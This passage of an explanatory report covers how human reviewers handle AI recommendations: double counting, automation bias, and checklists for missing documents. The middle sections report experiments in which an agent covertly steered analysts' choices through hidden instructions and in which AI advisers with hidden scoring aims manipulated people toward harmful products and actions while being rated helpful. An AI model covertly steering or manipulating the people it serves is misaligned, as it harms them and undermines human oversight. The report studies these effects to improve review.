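| It never reached the office | No help | Reveals a gap | No help | May prompt a call to the man |

### Comparing the remedies

A list of unread documents is easy to produce, since the system can record which files it processed. The evidence that it helps reviewers is indirect. In the fault-tree experiment, people attributed 14 in 100 failures to the ignition when it had its own branch, and largely forgot such problems when it did not. The entries need to be specific, such as "Hospital letter, 20 March, not read", so that the reviewer knows what to open. A general warning like "this summary may be incomplete" doesn't identify a document, and the students in Brenner and colleagues' experiments still did not adjust enough when they had a general warning.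 The list could also falsely reassure reviewers. In the kidney transplant case, the tool had processed the note, so a list of unread notes would not have included it.

In *Risk*, a guide for a committee of the US National Research Council, Fischhoff recommends checklists for journalists who have to piece together a story from several experts. He observes that patients could always ask their doctor about side effects the doctor has not mentioned, but rarely do. The best test of the idea used AI judges. Fox and colleagues found that none of the eight ordinary judges reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than complete ones. Judges improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method detected 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes, while another detected 24.6% and wrongly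 flagged 2.7%.

These detection rates are low, and people might not improve by the same amount, but the reason for the improvement seems to apply to them too. A reviewer can answer "is there a document that explains the missed appointments?" by checking the file, which isn't possible with "is anything missing?" Like a fault tree, though, a checklist may lead reviewers to forget whatever it leaves out. The office should therefore add an item whenever an appeal reveals a kind of document that reviewers had overlooked.

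Both remedies depend on access to the originals, which Kahl and colleagues also say physicians may need. But reviewers who have access may not use it. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), a study of 30 people, participants opened slightly fewer search results when AI summaries were available. The difference may be due to chance, but summaries are meant to save people from reading the original, and a reviewer who reads every file in full gains little from one.

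Software can direct reviewers to the parts of the file worth reading. When Bedi and colleagues highlighted source sentences that were probably missing from the summary, the share of omissions that clinicians found on their own rose from 50.4% to 60.3%. Coverage reached 79.0% with the tool's help, and the reviews took no longer. On long documents, however, the tool had to highlight 62–72% of the source, so clinicians would still have to read most of it. *OmitEHR* (2026) instead ranks the likely omissions. Two clinicians looked at its top ten for each of 25 hospital summaries. At least one considered 56.4% of the items meaningful, but both agreed on only 28.4%. Since clinicians can differ this much about what matters, an office should decide which documents count before it buys a tool to find them. Such tools can also raise false alarms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026)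 lists 37 cases in which an AI reviewing a scientific paper flagged something as missing that was in the paper.

Asking "what would change this decision?" before approval has the best evidence from people, although the experiment involved students and legal cases. Brenner and colleagues gave 149 students one side of two disputes. Half of them first rated whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This multiple-choice question cut the gap between those who had read the plaintiff's side and those who had read the defendant's from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, the students who were asked expected the unseen arguments to be almost as strong, which suggests that the others had not thought about them. Brenner and colleagues think writing out the other side's arguments might help even more, much as Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons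 for Confidence*, had people list reasons for and against each possible answer before choosing.

However, the students knew which side was missing, while a benefits reviewer may never think of a hospital. Gehlbach and colleagues suggest listing one's remaining questions before judging, but they did not test this, and participants in their study who lacked half the information did not report more questions than the rest. A vague prompt is therefore unlikely to help much. A question such as "Which document would make you continue this payment, and where did you look for it?" is harder to answer without opening the file. Reviewers who see it hundreds of times a day will probably start typing the same reply, so the office might ask it only for decisions that take money away.

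If the hospital letter never reached the office, searching the file will not find it. The reviewer would have to phone the man and delay the decision until he answers. That takes much longer than any other check, but he is the only person certain to know where he was on those two days.

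## Check whether reviewers can tell their own judgement from the AI's

A reviewer who has the whole file, including the hospital letter, can still misjudge how much weight to give the information in it. The AI's advice may repeat evidence the reviewer has already considered. A long, fluent explanation may make the advice seem more reliable than it is. After an hour working with an AI, reviewers may present its opinion as their own without noticing.

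### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a radiologist examines a scan for a disease that the patient is as likely to have as not, so the starting odds are 1 to 1. The radiologist's reading favours disease 4 to 1, meaning that scans that look like this to the radiologist are four times as common among patients with the disease as among those without it. An AI's reading of the same scan favours disease 9 to 1. If the two readings are independent, the radiologist can use Bayes' rule to update the starting odds by multiplying them by both ratios. This gives odds of 1 × 4 × 9 = 36 to 1, a probability of 36/37 or about 97%.

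Independent means here that one reading does not help to predict the other, either among patients who have the disease or among those who don't. Two readings of a single scan rarely meet this condition. If the same shadow made both the radiologist and the AI suspect disease, multiplying the ratios counts the shadow twice. To avoid this, the radiologist should count only what their own reading adds once the AI's is known:

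odds of disease = starting odds × ratio for the AI's reading × ratio for the reviewer's reading, given the AI's

If the AI's reading already contains everything the radiologist saw, the last ratio is 1 and the odds are 9 to 1, or 90%. A radiologist who arrives at 97% is double counting, which means treating the AI's advice as fresh evidence when it rests on facts the radiologist has already weighed. The patient has a 10% chance of being healthy, but the radiologist puts it below 3%. In a hospital that starts treatment without a further test once the probability passes 95%, this patient would miss the test.

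Complete overlap is an extreme case. Two readers of the same scan make different mistakes, so the radiologist's reading usually adds some information. If it doubled the odds, they would be 18 to 1, or a probability of about 95%.

Double counting also does damage when the reviewer and the AI disagree, as the second row of the table shows.

| | Readings are independent | AI's reading contains all the radiologist saw |
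|---|---|---|
| Radiologist favours disease 4 to 1, AI favours disease 9 to 1 | 36 to 1 (97%) | 9 to 1 (90%) |
| Radiologist favours no disease 4 to 1, AI favours disease 9 to 1 | 2.25 to 1 (69%) | 9 to 1 (90%) |

With complete overlap, the AI's odds of 9 to 1 already account for the radiologist's doubts. A radiologist who lowers the odds again for those doubts ends up at 69% instead of 90%. Double counting therefore makes reviewers too confident when the AI agrees with them and too ready to overrule it when it disagrees.

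In an experiment first released in 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found this error among professional radiologists. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions about a chest X-ray and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used. The history improved the diagnoses, but on average the AI's predictions did not, although the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The researchers compared the radiologists' probabilities with those that Bayes' rule would give, and found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading and ignored the overlap between the two. When radiologist and AI agree, these errors partly offset each other, because counting an opinion twice does less harm if it is given little weight. When they disagree, both errors favour the radiologist's own view. The researchers concluded that,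 unless the errors can be corrected, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

### Overrating one's own evidence

A later experiment also found that people made too little use of the AI, but for a different reason. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people online to judge whether statements were true or false. The AI gave each statement a calibrated probability of being true, so about 90% of the statements it rated at 90% were true. When the AI was nearly certain, participants who saw its estimate did worse than if they had simply adopted it. Mistakes in combining the AI's estimate with their own judgement accounted for at least 7.7% of participants' wrong answers.

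These people responded to the AI's estimates about as strongly as they should have, and almost the whole problem was that they gave too much weight to their own impressions. In the radiology experiment, the researchers instead blamed too little confidence in the AI. The results may differ because one group were trained professionals and the other had no training in the task, but neither experiment tests this.

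Both groups look like reviewers who override the AI too often, but they probably need different help. The radiologists might give the AI more weight if they saw figures on its accuracy, while the fact-checkers needed to learn how often they were wrong. An office that sees many false overrides should find out which problem it has before it runs a training course on trusting the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested several ways of dividing the work. The most accurate was to let the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high and have people decide the rest. Showing people the AI's estimate for the remaining cases made almost no difference. When people had to decide every case, as the law may require, showing them the estimate did help. So people's difficulty combining evidence is a reason to be careful with AI advice, but it doesn't follow that an office should hide the advice.

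Reviewers can guard against double counting by asking what information they have that the AI did not. In the invented case of the woman with the late wage, a reviewer who looks at the same bank entry as the AI and also takes it for regular income adds little, and should not feel much surer than before. Calling her employer would add a great deal. A reviewer who disagrees with the AI should also ask whether it has already taken their reason for disagreeing into account.

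### Judging how reliable an answer is

To weigh advice properly, a reviewer needs some idea of how likely it is to be right, and often the only clue is its wording. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable this clue is. They gave language models multiple-choice and short-answer questions and recorded the probability each model assigned internally to its answer, which users do not normally see. Participants then read the model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

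When people read the models' default explanations, they overestimated how accurate the answers were. Steyvers and colleagues measured a calibration gap, the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the model's own, and a discrimination gap, the difference in how well people and models could tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

For a reviewer, the ability to discriminate matters more than calibration. In the version of the invented office where 20 of the 400 daily recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who gives every recommendation a 95% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which 20 to override.

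Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, for example by admitting doubt where confidence was low, both gaps shrank. The models in the study are now several generations old, and most participants had no special knowledge of the questions, so a caseworker with a current model may do better or worse. The office can measure this by taking a few dozen cases whose right answers it knows and asking reviewers how likely each recommendation is to be right. If they average 96% for the right recommendations and 94% for the wrong ones, the explanations are not helping them find errors.

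Explanations may be so reassuring partly because of the illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one understands how something works in more detail than one does. *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (Rozenblit and Keil, 2002) describes this illusion. Participants rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets, wrote out step by step how some of them worked, and then rated their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. People were much less overconfident about facts, such as the names of capital cities, and about how to carry out familiar procedures.

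This illusion differs from the illusion of information adequacy, which concerns facts the reviewer has never seen. A reviewer may have every document and still be unable to explain how the AI got from a wage of 600 to a payment of 215. Rozenblit and Keil's experiments didn't involve AI explanations, so applying their findings to review is an inference. But a reviewer can easily use their method by closing the AI's explanation and writing down the steps from the evidence to the decision, including which wage counted, for which month and under which rule. Nobody can do this 400 times a day, but a team leader could ask each reviewer to do it for one or two cases a day, chosen at random after the decision.

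### The analysts and the coin flip

A reviewer's written account tests their understanding only if they did not borrow it from the AI, and people may be unable to tell whether they did. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption on 50 professional analysts in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, released in October 2026.

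All 50 analysts had experience in causal inference, the statistics of working out what caused what. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised a voluntary advice service for its farms. The analysts had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to all farms or ending it. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the board wanted to see a gain of about 3–4%.

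On the way, each analyst had to make four choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists together with their options:

- measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost
- compare farms by their level of productivity, with adjustments, or by how it changed over time
- estimate the effect for all members or only for the farms enrolled in the service
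- count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produce more

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. A competent analyst could defend either option each time. The researchers put the results of the coin flips into hidden instructions. They also told the agent to stay honest, not to falsify data and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

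The analysts matched the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored it. Assuming nobody picked an option merely because the agent opposed it, the agent's preference determined about 72% of the choices. In another 14%, the analyst would have picked the agent's option anyway, and in the remaining 14%, the analyst chose the other option regardless. Even analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. Research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference, according to 凤凰网.

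The coin flip on the final recommendation had less effect. It moved the share recommending an option by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This makes sense, because a choice of measure can push an estimate above or below the board's threshold. The researchers label this analysis exploratory, and it covers only 50 recommendations.

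### What the analysts said about their choices

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions correctly, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Nobody suspected that someone had assigned the agent's preferences, and analysts who had followed it every time were just as confident in their recommendation as the rest.

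The 15% probably overstates how far people had lost track. Someone who has to justify a method will normally give reasons for it, and may remember who suggested them without mentioning it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. Either way, a manager reading the file sees what looks like an expert's own reasoning, and can't tell from it that a coin flip could have produced the opposite argument.

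Older research suggests that experts are no better at noticing such influence. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which estate agents valued properties after seeing listing prices that researchers had manipulated. The prices swayed the agents as much as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted being influenced, while the agents largely denied it and pointed to the property's features and their professional judgement.

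### Why following the agent was not an error

Both options were defensible, so an analyst who sided with the agent made no mistake, and the result doesn't measure catch rates or over-reliance. A busy analyst might reasonably think that either measure will do and accept the one offered. It is also legitimate for an analyst to change their mind because of a good argument, even if an AI made it.

The agent influenced the analysts without deceiving anyone. It argued for one side and rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. Cornelißen reports that in 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

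Working with the agent also had clear benefits. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The coin flips determined what the agent argued for, not who got to use it, so other differences between the groups may explain part of this large gap. Still, an organisation that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence would probably get slower work with more mistakes.

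How people use an agent also seems to matter. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) observed 20 professionals attempting the same data-science test with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and they finished less of the test. With 20 people this is only suggestive, but it shows that a low error rate on one task does not carry over to every task.

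The trial has some weaknesses. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from picking the analysis that gives the best result. No choice of analysis could plausibly turn 50% into 86%, so the late registration matters more for borderline results such as the 17 points. The trial also used a single task with invented data, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. Almost a third had no more than two years' experience as analysts. A caseworker who has applied the same rules for ten years might have firmer opinions than they did.

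The agent in the trial also had instructions to take sides, unlike an ordinary agent. But an ordinary agent may still favour certain options. Cornelißen reports that in a further test, an agent without such instructions chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

In another experiment, following the AI was a mistake. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people each consult an AI adviser about three everyday problems. Some people chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to deal with something upsetting, such as a fight with a close friend. The researchers designed one of the four options for each problem to be best and the other three to be harmful. The harmful products included one that did not exist and one that locked the buyer into a subscription. *PNAS*, the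 journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published the experiment in September 2026.

Participants rated the options, talked to an adviser and rated the options again. There were three kinds of adviser. One was neutral and tried to help, one had the hidden aim of steering the person towards a particular harmful option, and one had the same aim plus a set of psychological tactics. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) explains that the hidden aim was a scoring rule, which gave the adviser 100 points if the person ended up with the target option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones and nothing for the best one.

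In the emotional problems, people moved to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either of the steering advisers, compared with 13% with the neutral one. In the product choices, the figure was about 60% with the steering advisers. For the neutral adviser, the preprint gives 36% in its abstract and 28% in its results, both well below 60%. The steering adviser that used persuasion tactics was not reliably more effective than the one with no special training in persuasion.

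Most people were satisfied with the advice. In the product choices, 87% of those with the plain steering adviser and 79% of those with the tactical one called it helpful, against 97.5% for the neutral adviser. In the same choices, 13% of those with the plain adviser and 29% of those with the tactical one mentioned a possible ulterior motive without being asked, while nobody with the neutral adviser did. In the emotional problems, the differences were too small to rule out chance.

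The choices were hypothetical and the participants were not professional reviewers. The advisers also had at least ten turns of conversation and a profile of each participant's personality, far more than a tool that gives a one-line recommendation would have. Even so, an organisation should not treat its reviewers' satisfaction with a tool as a sign that the tool serves the people affected. In the invented benefits office, a supplier whose fee depends on how many payments it stops would have a motive that the reviewers could not see on the screen.

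### Keeping a record of where a judgement came from

Warning reviewers that an AI may influence them will probably not be enough. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty while a biased AI suggested words. Their opinions moved towards the AI's side without their noticing, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards prevented this.

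Reviewers can instead record the source of each important belief while they work. In the invented office, the note on the woman's housing payment might read "The claim of regular income came from the AI. I checked the payslip and found one late payment." Cornelißen suggests also noting which alternatives the agent proposed and which the person examined. Such notes take time, so they make most sense where the rules leave room for judgement.

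The conversation log is more reliable than anybody's memory. In 77% of decisions in the coin-flip trial, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position (coincidentally, 77% of analysts also repeated its arguments). A manager with the logs can check who raised an option first and whether the wording of a justification comes from the AI. The manager should not count copied wording as a second opinion, though it doesn't make the decision wrong.

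The clearest comparison comes from having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. This may not stop them from changing their minds, since people in the *PNAS* experiment had rated every option beforehand and many still moved to a harmful one. But nobody could have shown that change without the first ratings.

### Asking for the case against

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should present the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. They tested neither idea. The nearest evidence is from an experiment by Brenner and colleagues, where students who had to think about the other side's arguments were much less swayed by the side they had read.

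Reviewers can follow Turner's recommendation with existing products by giving the agent standing instructions to point out each choice it makes and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. The reviewer should then be able to say how the alternative would change the conclusion. For the farming cooperative, this would mean calculating the effect per hectare and per unit of cost, and telling the board if only one of the two passed the threshold.

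An AI agent asked to argue against the option it favours may write a weak case, and one with a hidden aim has a strong incentive to do so. For important decisions, the office could ask a colleague to write the case against, or start a new session in which the AI sees only the file and the instruction to argue for the opposite decision.

### Comparing reviewers who use the same model

A pattern across reviewers might show whether the AI shaped their decisions, which a single reviewer's file cannot. Suppose the invented office's rules allow a caseworker to average irregular wages over three months or twelve. If nine of ten reviewers who use the same assistant choose three months, their agreement could reflect good sense, office habit or the assistant's tendency to suggest three months. A manager who treated the ten decisions as independent judgements would be double counting on a larger scale.

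The office can first run the assistant alone on the same files several times to see what it tends to choose. It is hard to predict how consistent those choices will be. The unprompted agent in the farming task was very consistent, but in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 copies of Claude Code given the same stock-market data and the same six hypotheses differed substantially in which measures they used. If the assistant varies that much and the reviewers still agree, something other than the assistant probably explains their agreement.

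Variation between people can also come from their prior opinions rather than careful judgement. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compared coding agents with human research teams that had studied immigration. Human teams opposed to immigration more often counted immigrants already living in a country and looked at fewer countries, while teams in favour more often counted new arrivals across more countries. Giving agents an anti-immigration opinion in their instructions did not detectably change their methods or results. Reviewers who ignore the AI may therefore bring in their own preferences, and the office should want to know about those too.

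To separate the assistant's influence from everything else, the office could copy the coin flip by having the assistant suggest three months on a random half of a set of practice files and twelve months on the rest. If reviewers chose three months in 80% of the first group and 30% of the second, their choices would depend on the assistant's suggestion in about half of the cases. The practice files should come from closed cases so that the test doesn't affect anyone's payment.

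## Recognise automation bias, and decide whether the reviewer should judge first

The analysts in the farming trial could follow the agent without making a mistake. But when an AI's recommendation is wrong, following it is an error. A common cause is automation bias, the habit of relying on automated advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. They make an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Suppose the AI in the invented benefits office also flags payments that look too low. The clerk makes an error of omission if the AI fails to flag a woman's underpayment and the clerk therefore never opens her file.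 The clerk makes an error of commission if the AI recommends stopping her payment and the clerk agrees, although the payslip on the screen shows she is entitled to it.

If an office sends its reviewers only the flagged cases, they have no chance to stop a wrong recommendation in the rest, as they might if they saw every case. The office's catch rate may still look good, because it leaves out errors in the files nobody opened. To find those errors, someone has to check a random sample of the unflagged files.

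### Students and pilots in simulators

In Skitka's main experiment, 80 students used a simplified flight simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. These students knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events in the session, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

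Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. Researchers usually cite the experiment from a journal article, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?*

The students did this even though they underrated the aid, thinking on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

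Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator of a highly automated cockpit. The pilots missed about 55% of the events in which the automation failed without warning. When the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire, every pilot who faced the alarm shut the engine down, although its other instruments read normally. That choice is defensible, since ignoring a real fire is much worse than needlessly losing one engine. The pilots' later recall is harder to explain, because they tended to remember other signs of fire that had not been there. Reviewers' written reasons may contain similar errors, which matters to an office that relies on them.

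In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Telling students that they must verify every instruction, adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen, and giving the pilot a co-pilot made no reliable difference. Training that explained the two kinds of error and how to avoid them helped a little. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. Such training is cheap enough to be worth giving, but an office should not expect it to prevent most errors.

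### How attention moves away from the evidence

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain both kinds of error by what people attend to. People who supervise a machine usually have other work, and checking the machine takes attention from it. How much they check depends on how reliable and consistent the machine has been, their attitude to technology and how much else they have to do. If the machine is usually right and the other work is pressing, they shift their attention to that work and away from the underlying evidence, such as the gauges or the payslip.

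If the machine fails to flag a problem, nothing else draws the reviewer's attention to it, and the result is an error of omission. If the machine gives wrong advice, the reviewer may follow it, which is an error of commission. The reviewer may not open the evidence that contradicts the advice, may open it but give it less weight than the advice, or may look straight at it without taking it in. So a log showing that a reviewer opened the payslip does not prove that the reviewer checked it.

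The process also reinforces itself. Since the machine is right most of the time, skipping a check usually does no harm, and people learn that they can do without it. Noticing a failure makes them check more, and tends to change their behaviour more than a run of correct outputs does. But the less people check, the less likely they are to notice a failure, so the correction may come very late.

One of Skitka's results does not fit this account well. If the students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have followed the target better with the aid than without it, but their tracking did not detectably improve. Perhaps some of them thought they could leave the gauges to the aid and stopped watching, without using the spare attention for anything else.

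### Wrong advice about mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

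| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 82% | 46% |

These figures do not show how many errors the wrong suggestions caused. Nobody graded the mammograms without suggestions, so part of the gap may be due to correct suggestions improving the other grades.

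A more recent experiment by Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham did include unaided readings. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports that ten readers examined a set of mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial tool. In the 14 cases where the tool had missed a cancer, the median reader found 71% of the cancers without the tool and 39% with it. The cancers readers missed when using the tool are errors of omission, since the tool had marked nothing there.

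The readers also moved their eyes a little less over these images, with 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47, and each fixation was slightly shorter. These differences seem too small to explain a drop of 32 percentage points on their own. The readers may have looked at a suspicious spot and decided it was harmless because the tool had not marked it.

When the tool put a mark on something harmless, the readers correctly cleared 39% of cases, up from 21% without the tool. The tool scored each mark from 0 to 100, and in one normal mammogram its highest score was 35. Six of the ten readers wrongly called this woman back without the tool, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them.

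### Wrong advice from language models

Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, includes a randomised trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians even though they had all been trained in AI literacy. Sánchez cautions that most of the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs, which cannot establish how large or lasting the harm is.

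In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee doctors graded breast images and then chose how to manage the patient, sometimes after seeing a wrong risk estimate from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases they had graded correctly, they still changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate. A wrong grade with the right management occurred in only 4.3%. An organisation that tests only whether its reviewers read the evidence correctly could miss cases where they read it correctly but act wrongly. In the benefits office, a clerk might record the woman's wages accurately and still approve a decision that does not follow from them.

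### Teachers and the harsh grade

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed more than 1,300 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a grade that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient. They told some that another teacher had given the grade and others that an AI had, but changed nothing else. The teachers could then revise the grade, and the researchers measured how far the revised grade was from a fair one.

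The teachers corrected lenient grades about equally well whether they thought an AI or a person had given them. They were less likely to correct a harsh grade if they thought it came from an AI, and the remaining unfairness was 22% larger, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. Megalokonomou suggests that people take strictness from an AI as a sign of competence. If the same is true of caseworkers, they would be more likely to accept a wrong recommendation to stop a payment than a wrong one to continue it. Nobody has tested this, but an office can find out by calculating the catch rate separately for each kind of error.

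Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, points to a mismatch between what the teachers said about AI and what they did. Similarly, Skitka's students underrated the aid but followed it anyway. Asking reviewers how much they trust the system is therefore a poor substitute for testing them with wrong recommendations.

### Experience, workload and a good record

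Experience at the task usually helps, though not always enough. The most experienced radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues resisted wrong suggestions better than the others but still got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a clearer difference. Its nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries, and in some scans the AI had marked a bulge that was not there. The inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans normal without the AI and 23% with it. The very experienced readers called 63% normal both times. With only about three readers at each level, one expert who was unusually resistant to the AI's suggestions could change the result.

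Monash Business School reports that the teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade were younger, had postgraduate qualifications or described themselves as confident with technology. An office that chooses its keenest AI users as reviewers may therefore be choosing people who are less likely to challenge the AI.

Workload matters because tasks compete for a reviewer's attention. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that people overlook automation failures mainly when they have other tasks to do at the same time, and that practice alone does not prevent this. A reviewer who also answers the phone is more like Skitka's students than like someone who only reads files.

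People check a system's outputs less when they have seen it perform well. Telling reviewers how accurate the system was in testing can have the same effect. An organisation should still give reviewers these figures, but it also has to tell them when the figures are no longer true.

### Following a good tool can be sensible

One could object that many of these people behaved reasonably. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the AI is right more often than the reviewer is alone. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The cases they both get right count equally towards both totals, so the AI's higher total must come from being right in most of the disagreements. A reviewer who knows nothing else about the case should then defer to the AI.

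Skitka's figures support the objection. On the 88 events that the aid handled properly, students with it responded correctly to 83, compared with 72 for students without it. On the 12 events where it failed, students with it made about six more errors than those without it. Overall, students with the aid got 89 of 100 events right, and those without it got 84. The gains and losses would have cancelled out if the aid had failed on about 20 events and students had relied on it just as much.

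A recent medical experiment had an even more favourable balance of corrections to new errors. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, had radiologists classify deposits in the neck arteries from written scan reports. With help from the language model DeepSeek-R1, two junior radiologists raised their share of correct classifications from 62% to 88%. They went from right to wrong in 33 of 800 readings, and the totals imply that they went from wrong to right in 241. They always did the unaided round first, so practice may explain some of the gain. Even so, a hospital would be wrong to withhold the model just to prevent the 33 new errors.

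But a reviewer who always gives way catches no errors, and the office is paying for nothing. A reviewer is useful exactly when something in the file shows that the general rule fails, such as a payslip that contradicts the summary. Skitka's students had that kind of evidence every time, because they knew that the gauges were never wrong. The teachers may have believed that an AI grades more accurately than a colleague, which would justify some extra deference but would not explain why they deferred only to harsh grades.

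### Distrust and selective trust

People can also rely on an AI too little. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, warns of both automation bias and algorithm aversion. The term "algorithm aversion" comes from experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Under-reliance was the problem in the four medical studies where clinicians working with AI failed to beat the better of the two working alone.

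The two biases need opposite remedies, so a general warning against trusting the AI will make reviewers worse if they already override too many correct recommendations. An office may have both problems at once, with different reviewers or different kinds of case.

A third possibility is that officials follow the AI when its advice fits their prejudices and overrule it when it does not. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) calls this selective adherence. In each of its three experiments in the Netherlands, people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In the second, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group concerned, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

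The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more careful. That is plausible, but the best evidence from actual officials is still negative. The American judges who departed from risk scores mostly to detain people show that overrides can still lean in one direction. An office can check its own overrides for this by comparing override rates for claimants from different groups, separately for recommendations that help the claimant and those that hurt.

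### Asking the reviewer to answer first

The usual remedy for automation bias is judging first, in which reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. It is a form of cognitive forcing, which covers designs that make people think about a case before they can accept a suggestion. Reviewers who have already examined the evidence are expected to treat the AI's answer as a reason to look again, not as a starting point.

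Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To trust or to think*, provided much of the early support for having reviewers judge first. In an experiment with 199 people and a simulated AI, they tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting the AI's suggestion. One recorded the participant's own answer first, one showed the suggestion only on request, and one made participants wait for it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more. Because the main result pools all three designs, it does not show that judging first works by itself.

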